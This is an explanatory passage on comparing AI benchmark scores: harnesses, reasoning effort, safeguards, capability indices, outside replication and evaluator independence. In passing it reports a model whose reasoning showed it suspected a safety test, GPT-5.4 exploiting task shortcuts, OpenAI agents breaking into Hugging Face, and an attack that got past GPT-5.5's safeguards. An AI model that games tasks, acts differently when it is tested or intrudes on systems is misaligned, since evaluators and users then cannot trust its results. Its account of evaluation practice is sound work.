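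OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness, using tasks from the benchmark's semi-private set. ARC Prize calls the second kind the Provider Adapter because it uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

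| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

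Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than in its best run with the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

OpenAI emphasised Astra's higher score, 99.9%. It said on its launch page that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and its results table put the score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed to match real-world use, but did not mention that the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

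ARC Prize gave both figures in the first line of its summary, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a researcher ranking models needs that score. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the features its developer built for it, so that score would be more useful to a firm that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features.

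Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3% from July would involve more similar harnesses, but it would fail the first condition because Sol's score came from the public games. Those games may be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them in ARC Prize's own harness, compared with its official 7.8%.

Comparisons between models and people also require a shared scoring rule. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that is a completion rate, while the models' scores also depend on the number of actions. A model's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't show that it is well below human level. From the game logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the models' scoring rule.

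### The same effort, safeguards and dates

In the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting moved Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. But using the same setting doesn't ensure the same budget, since the medium run cost almost twice as much as the max run. A fair comparison therefore needs the cost or the amount of output as well as the setting's name.

Reasoning effort also affected the comparison on an OpenAI test in which models must write working attacks on software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI first reported 5.5% for Sol, then changed this to 11.5%, according to a Fortune investigation that TNW describes. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reversing the change,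 so a reader who copies a score from a launch page should record the date.

Safeguards can change which model a score describes. When Claude Fable 5 declines a prompt, an evaluator can count a failure or pass the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators made different choices, and that Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. On a simple test with the same fallback rate, the choice could change the score by up to eight points, and an evaluator that used the fallback would be measuring a combination of two models.

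Adding a safeguard to only one model can reverse a ranking in a safety test. On OpenAI's internal test of misbehaviour during computer use, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% by itself and 4.3% with AutoReview, a safeguard for the company's AI agents. Opus 5 scored 11.5% without AutoReview. Sol looks worse than Opus 5 if neither has the safeguard, and better if only Sol has it. OpenAI avoided this unequal comparison by putting the results with AutoReview in a separate row.

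The last condition is the date range of the tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses older vulnerabilities, and 39.0% on the vulnerabilities from June to August. OpenAI built the newer test to guard against contamination, though the newer tasks may also be harder. Comparing two models is safest on tasks that appeared after both models' training data ended, because otherwise the more recently trained model may have seen more of the answers.

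### Linking models that took different tests

Two models may have no recent test in common. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with the world's leading ones using only published scores. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, but the leading developers in the study no longer reported either test, because strong models score near the maximum. No Indian model had a published score on ARC-AGI-3. Agarwal and Jain warn against treating such missing scores as evidence of gaps in ability.

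Other models that have taken both tests can provide a link. Epoch AI uses them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

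Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and test A has a difficulty of 140. Three models have taken them:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 27% | 140 |
| Q | 73% | Not taken | 150 |
| R | Not taken | 50% | 150 |

Model P scored 50% on test A, which puts its capability at 140, equal to the test's difficulty. It scored 27% on test B, and the formula gives 27% when capability is 10 points below difficulty, so test B's difficulty is 150. Model Q scored 73% on test A, which puts its capability 10 points above that test's difficulty, at 150. Model R scored 50% on test B, which also puts its capability at 150. Q and R are therefore equally capable on this scale, although they took different tests and Q scored higher.

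The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

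The same progress can look dramatic on one benchmark and modest on another because their slopes differ. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

### Why old values move

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new result can change the capability values of models that nobody has retested. In the example above, suppose more models take both tests and their scores lower the estimate of test B's difficulty from 150 to 147. Model R's estimated capability then also falls to 147, although its score is still 50%.

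New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such revisions. If almost every model scores near zero on a test, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate becomes more reliable once some models start to do well.

Published values on the index have changed. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on 160. A later table from Epoch AI gave the same models 162.5 and 161.7. New data may not be the only cause, since Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* refers to a fitting method that the organisation has since replaced for the main index. A forecaster should therefore take every value in a trend from the same edition. The 90% intervals in the later table largely overlap, running from 159.3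 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the change of leader was weak evidence that Fable 5 was more capable.

Linking also can't fix scores that were not comparable to begin with. Many of the scores that Ho, Denain and colleagues used came from outside sources, which generally tested different models with different harnesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models are scored on the scale, funded the original paper and employs two of its five authors, although the code is public.

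A single index score also doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted. A firm that needs only one kind of work should look at the benchmark for that work before the index.

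One point may also not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI suggests that a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Equal units matter more for claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, which compare distances on the scale, than for rankings of models.

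### A common harness or a tailored one

The ARC-AGI-3 results are part of a wider dispute about how to test models fairly. The main argument for a common harness is that every model is tested under the same conditions, so no developer gains by spending more on the software around its own model. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help.

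Testing two models with the same harness can still disadvantage one more than the other. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning removes something they depend on. A model trained to write everything down in its notes would lose less. A regulator who tests for dangerous abilities with such a harness could miss one in a model that depends on its earlier reasoning.

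A tailored harness reduces that risk, and its results are closer to what customers will get if they use the same software. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with its two settings, though it has an obvious interest in conditions that suit its products. Results also depend on who did the tuning. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says it got 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Opus 5, compared with an official 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up on the same games, most of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table came from the harness, and the tailored scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

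A harness can contribute so much to a score that the score no longer describes the model alone. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes separate advice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute on testing whole AI systems rather than models.

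Joint tests can help evaluators find which settings matter. If several institutes run the same tasks on the same version of a model, differences between their scores must come from the settings, the scoring or chance. The institutes can then change one setting at a time to find the cause. Singapore and AISI belong to the international network that ran the 2025 joint test of AI agents, along with institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. In its 2026 guidance, the network asks evaluators to use comparable settings and methods to generate a model's outputs, and comparable methods to score them.

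Evaluators can run every model in both a shared harness and one tailored to it, and label the results accordingly. This would have shown readers of OpenAI's table how much of Astra's lead depended on its harness. For the tailored runs to be fair, each developer should have the same time and budget for tuning, and should tune on tasks that don't count towards the score.

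## Having someone else run the test again

A published score is more credible if someone outside the company has run the same test and got a similar result. Developers' reports rarely include such a check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found an outside evaluation in only eight.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, identifies three uses for outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

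In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's work, for example by running Model M on the same 500 LedgerFix tasks to see whether it scores about 62% again. Repeating every test is expensive, so outsiders more often repeat only those with results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

An outsider can also confirm a result by reviewing the developer's methods and evidence. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it estimated their worst-case abilities by training them for misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the equipment and skills to repeat this, so the company asked outsiders to review its work instead. Their advice changed the final training procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt. Such a review can reveal a poor design, but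 it can't catch mistakes that occur only while the test is running.

A robustness assessment tests the same claim by a different method. An outsider might write new faulty accounts and see whether Model M still corrects about 62% of them. This can expose problems that confirmation would miss, since a second run of LedgerFix would repeat any errors in its answer key. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. They found a single attack method that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built their own harness to strengthen the attack.

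The Forum also accepts robustness assessments by a developer's own staff if those staff are sufficiently independent of the original testers, so readers should check whether an "independent" assessment came from outside the company.

Supplementation adds expertise the developer lacks, for example by having a biosecurity specialist help design a test. This may improve the test, but it doesn't provide a separate check on the result.

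### Repeating a test step by step

An outsider rerunning a test first has to obtain the same version of the tasks, which may require permission. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that Epoch AI may test any model on these problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Another institute would therefore need OpenAI's consent to rerun Epoch AI's tests.

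The next step is to choose the harness. To confirm a score, the outsider should copy the developer's harness as closely as possible. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest harness that a capable user might reasonably build.

The outsider then has to match the developer's effort. When AISI raised the budget for its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An outsider who repeated such a test with the smaller budget could get a much lower score even if the developer had reported its result accurately.

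Before the main run, it helps to reproduce a result that should be easy to match. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. It ran the model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The match made a faulty installation unlikely, but it was a weaker check on CAISI's coding and cyber tests because those used a separate agent harness with its own token budgets.

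During the main run, the outsider should record every technical failure and keep the transcripts. If the new score differs from the developer's, the last step is to work out how much of the difference chance could explain, then change one condition at a time to look for the cause of the rest.

For example, OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games was 30.5 points above ARC Prize's official score on the semi-private set. A third score, for the public games in ARC Prize's harness, shows that 25 points of the gap came from the change of harness and 5.5 from the change of games.

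### Developer scores and outside scores

| Model and test | Developer's result | Outside result | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% (OpenAI, December 2024) | About 10% (Epoch AI, April 2025) | Model version, computing and set of problems; possibly the harness |
| o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test | 59% (OpenAI, spring 2025) | 44% (SecureBio, 2025) | OpenAI asked for one answer and SecureBio for every correct answer; the questions also differed slightly |
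| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 38.3% (OpenAI, July 2026) | 7.8% (ARC Prize, 2026) | Memory features and set of games |
| DeepSeek V4 on GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek's published score | Reproduced (CAISI, 2026) | CAISI used the recommended settings |
| DeepSeek V4 overall | Better on DeepSeek's own evaluations | Worse on CAISI's evaluations (2026) | Partly different tests; CAISI used its own agent harness and budgets |

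The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, rival models scored around 2% on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report on BusinessGhana. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI tested the model in April 2025, after its public release, and got about 10%.

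Chance can't explain the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 180 problems in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch AI's. With sets of those sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, and the gap is about four times that.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or an easier selection of problems. The selection probably explains only part of the gap. The released model's score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if the 290 included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, and all 29 correct answers were on those 180, the model would have scored only about 16% on OpenAI's set.

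The model had also changed. According to Dataconomy (2025), ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, said the public version had smaller compute tiers and was "tuned for chat/product use". OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the public version for speed and practical use. Outsiders with only the public model therefore couldn't repeat the run that produced the 25%.

OpenAI had disclosed the lower performance in its December results, which included a figure that matched Epoch AI's. But many people remembered the 25%, which was a poor guide to the product customers could buy four months later.

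### Whether developers' scores run high

In all four pairs that disagree, the developer reported the better result. If developers were equally likely to report better or worse results than outsiders, all four differences would still be in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The sample is also biased. Three of the four pairs involve OpenAI, and a developer's score that turns out to be too high is more newsworthy than one that is confirmed. The settings differed too, so these pairs can't show whether developers exaggerate under comparable conditions.

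In a larger collection of results, Reuel and colleagues found 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 12 had scores from both the developer and an outsider. Outsiders also disagree with each other. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the software company Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, though Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may not describe the same model. About 98% of the MMLU-Pro results did not include the settings needed to investigate such gaps.

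Even if outside scores were consistently lower than developers' own, that could be because developers choose flattering conditions or because outsiders are worse at getting good performance from an unfamiliar model. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, and a skilled outsider may get a higher one. To measure any bias, someone would have to choose the models and tests in advance, match the settings and publish every pair of results, including those that agreed.

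### What outsiders can't test through a public interface

A model sold to the public comes with the developer's safeguards, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may show only that the model refused to answer. Limits on the number of requests can also prevent an outsider from collecting enough results. An outsider may be unable to repeat a test at all if the developer has withdrawn the tested version or never released it.

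The public interface may also hide the model's written reasoning. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by indicating that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a safety test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in a control condition. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the reassuring correct answers.

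*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, including the reasoning and outputs from versions without safeguards; switch filters on and off | The model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
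| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model on the evaluator's data; see the probability of each possible output | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 working days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity; test its filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

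Even AL1 gives an outsider much more than the public interface does. AL2 can make some tests far more efficient. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a harmful one-word answer, ten attempts would miss it about 74% of the time, but an evaluator who can see the output probabilities would find it immediately. AL3 would help evaluators find abilities that don't show up in the model's answers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

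Developers have reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a leaked description of a weakness could help attackers. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and issuing accounts that expire. They also argue that AL2 is already practical.

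They also believe their levels correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More time allows better tests, but it may delay a release, and the developer may change the model while evaluators are still testing an earlier version.

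### Who has the means to run a test

Access to a model is of little use to an evaluator without computing, staff or money. Adan and colleagues offer a framework with four parts:

- Power: who controls the test's design, and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: are they good enough for the purpose of the test, including the languages and places it is meant to cover?
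- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without someone else's approval?

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. No project that controlled its design but not its resources had more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence: Uganda's Sunbird AI, which used a research grant to test speech recognition, and South Africa's SAfriSenti, which used university hardware and some rented computing to test how well models recognise sentiment. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, so the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition.

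National wealth doesn't fully explain which countries run the models. In the international network's three joint tests, Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running them, and the public record doesn't show whether either country chose this arrangement.

How testers divide the work can affect the quality of the results. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to catch errors in Kiswahili, but the institutes leading the test controlled the grading tools. None of the 12 African projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings could not have informed the decision to release it.

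### Hidden test sets

An outside run on public tasks can reproduce a score that contamination has inflated, so some evaluators hide their tasks.

Sometimes the developer sees only part of a hidden test. Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for 50 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had the solutions to the rest, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups could show whether access to the solutions had helped. But with only 50 problems in one group, the 95% margin for the gap would be around 15 points for a model scoring about 40%, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

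AITE, the programme that NIST began in July 2026, keeps the whole test hidden. An organisation submits unpublished data with a task, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs the model on the data. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host and promises to publish each model's name, task and score, with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and video events. The evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and the agency hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

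For now, the programme is most useful to people whose work resembles one of these tasks. NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to others. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. The first three tests don't cover dangerous abilities or safeguards, so they can't confirm a developer's claims about safety.

Running a hidden test can expose its questions to the developer, because every prompt to a closed model normally passes through the developer's servers. An open-weight model can be run by another company instead. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks to keep its FrontierMath problems secure, after checking on public benchmarks that the model performed as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. Fireworks had so many connection failures that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from the three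 easier tiers instead of the full set, which widened the margin of error.

### How outside runs go wrong

Weak elicitation is a common problem. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased its FrontierMath token budget tenfold because models were reaching the limit more often. It then retested only some of the recent, high-performing models, so some older scores still reflected the smaller budget.

OpenAI considers avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness summarised earlier work instead of losing it. It asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent. This reduces the risk of a misleadingly low score, but it also gives OpenAI influence over a test of its own model. Evaluators could keep more of their independence by reporting both the Codex result and one from a harness they chose themselves.

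Too little time makes elicitation worse. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but often can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. If they find nothing in a week, that is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

Technical faults can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, network errors or timeouts affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and the scoring generally counted such attempts as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem solved. If Grok 4 had solved all eight of those problems, it would have scored 19%. That outcome is unlikely, but the published margin of 2 points didn't allow for it. Epoch AI disclosed the errors, so readers could make this calculation.

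Faults in the test environment can have a similar effect. Missing files or unreliable tools can make a task impossible, and an unintended shortcut can make it trivial. The outsider may have to read the transcripts to notice. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Its reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks it appeared to have solved, and removing those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

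## Establishing whether the evaluator is independent

Repeating an evaluation does little to settle doubts about a score if the evaluators depend on the developer. When an outside institute confirms that Model M scores 62% on LedgerFix, a reader should ask who could have rewarded the institute for a good result or punished it for a bad one. Almost every evaluator has some such tie, so its independence depends on how strong the ties are and what it has done about them.

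### Ties that can bend a result

An evaluator's ties to the developer are more likely to influence small choices than to lead it to invent a score. These choices include how long to spend on elicitation, which failed runs to exclude, and whether a worrying transcript appears in the summary. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on forensic experts showing that bias can affect what people notice and which evidence they pursue, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone.

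| Tie | How it can bend a result | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An owner can appoint the evaluator's managers and shares in its profits | Shareholders and board members |
| Fees | The evaluator wants the next contract, and the developer could hire someone more lenient | Who chose the evaluator, and whether the fee depends on the findings |
| Other business | A bad result could cost the evaluator a bigger contract for something else | Consulting, software deals and partnerships |
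| Donated computing | The donor can stop the supply | The value of the gift and the terms for withdrawing it |
| Equity held by staff | A bad result could reduce the value of a tester's own shares | Shareholdings of staff and their families |
| Job offers | A tester may want to please a future employer | Past jobs, current jobs and pending offers |
| Donors with stakes | The evaluator's donor gains if the developer prospers | The main donors and their investments |
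| The wish to be invited back | The developer decides who tests its next model | Whether a contract or a law guarantees future access |

Some of these ties can make a result too harsh. An evaluator that belongs to a rival developer would gain from a bad score, and so might one whose donors want evidence that AI is dangerous.

Donated computing is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. They also cite an argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

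Equity is a common problem because many people with the skills to evaluate AI have worked for a developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that former employees usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. A tester who has left a company may therefore still have much of their savings in it.

A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its government may care which country's model ranks first. CAISI, for example, is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American business. CAISI rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 lower than DeepSeek did. This doesn't prove bias, because their tests partly differed, but readers have reason to give more weight to the parts of CAISI's work that someone in another country could repeat. A government may also be lenient with a domestic developer whose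 investment it wants.

Joint testing by several governments reduces this problem only if more than one of them controls the method. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge also ran the models in all three of the international network's published exercises.

### Evidence that payment changes findings

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. Some of those outsiders received money from developers they were helping to evaluate. The mapping includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclosed, so it may have missed others.

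Such payments have been linked to failures in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and Kalkar and colleagues blame this arrangement for ratings that hid the risk of bad mortgages. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. But these are famous failures, chosen with hindsight, and many auditors whose clients pay them do honest work. To find out whether payment changes findings, someone has to compare similar audits under different payment arrangements.

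Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put 233 plants into a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The experiment ran for two years and changed several things for the first group:

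- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the cost of careful work.
- Other technicians made back-checks, in which they returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

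The researchers also back-checked plants in the ordinary system and found that its audits were inaccurate. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was too high. Auditors who worked in both systems were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from hiring more honest people.

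The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the ordinary system, a modest reduction relative to the differences between plants. The plants with the highest emissions, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator, reduced them the most.

The same incentive exists in AI evaluation when a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, especially if a score just under a threshold allows a release to go ahead. But several differences make it hard to predict how large the effect would be:

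- The changes in Gujarat came as a package, so the experiment doesn't show what central payment would achieve alone.
- Two honest technicians should get similar readings from the same chimney, while two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores by using different harnesses. A back-check on an AI evaluation would have to repeat the original settings.
- Random assignment requires a supply of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test the most advanced models.
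- The plants had a legal duty to accept an audit. A developer can often refuse.
- AI evaluators often publish their methods and have reputations to protect, so they may be more accurate to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were. Nobody has run a comparable experiment to find out.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that letting a client choose and pay its examiner can corrupt the findings, but readers can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from an AI score.

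### FrontierMath, Accenture and METR

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's high score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said that its agreement had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

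No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems and solutions it held, but for six weeks readers had no reason to ask whether it had. Epoch AI also published its own, much lower score for the released o3 despite the funding. The most serious fault was the secrecy, which prevented contributors from deciding whether to work on those terms.

Anthropic disclosed its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture from the start. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists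 yet.

Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that has built so much of its work around a product could be embarrassed to find it unsafe, and has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. This tie would remain even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluations.

METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It does accept model access and tokens from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR therefore has no fee to lose by publishing a harsh report, but it could lose the developer's cooperation.

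### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for judging their own independence. They know the practical problems well but also have an interest in rules they can meet.

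AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. Its main conditions are:

- **Control.** The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. A checklist asks, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any stake that a competitor holds in it.
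- **Shares.** People must not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.
- **Judgement.** The evaluator decides the scope of the test, the methods and how to present the results.
- **Technical access.** The evaluator can at least send the model any queries it wants, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Computing.** The evaluator has enough to explore unexpected results and repeat tests.
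- **Time.** The evaluator has long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator explains its methods.

These are minimum conditions for one evaluation. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. It doesn't cover whether that access will continue for the next model.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, setting stricter terms for evaluators who work inside developers. Under these terms, no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The Forum also asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, and wants funding that will continue after an unflattering report. Leaders of several evaluation organisations signed the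 letter, and their organisations could gain work if companies follow it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

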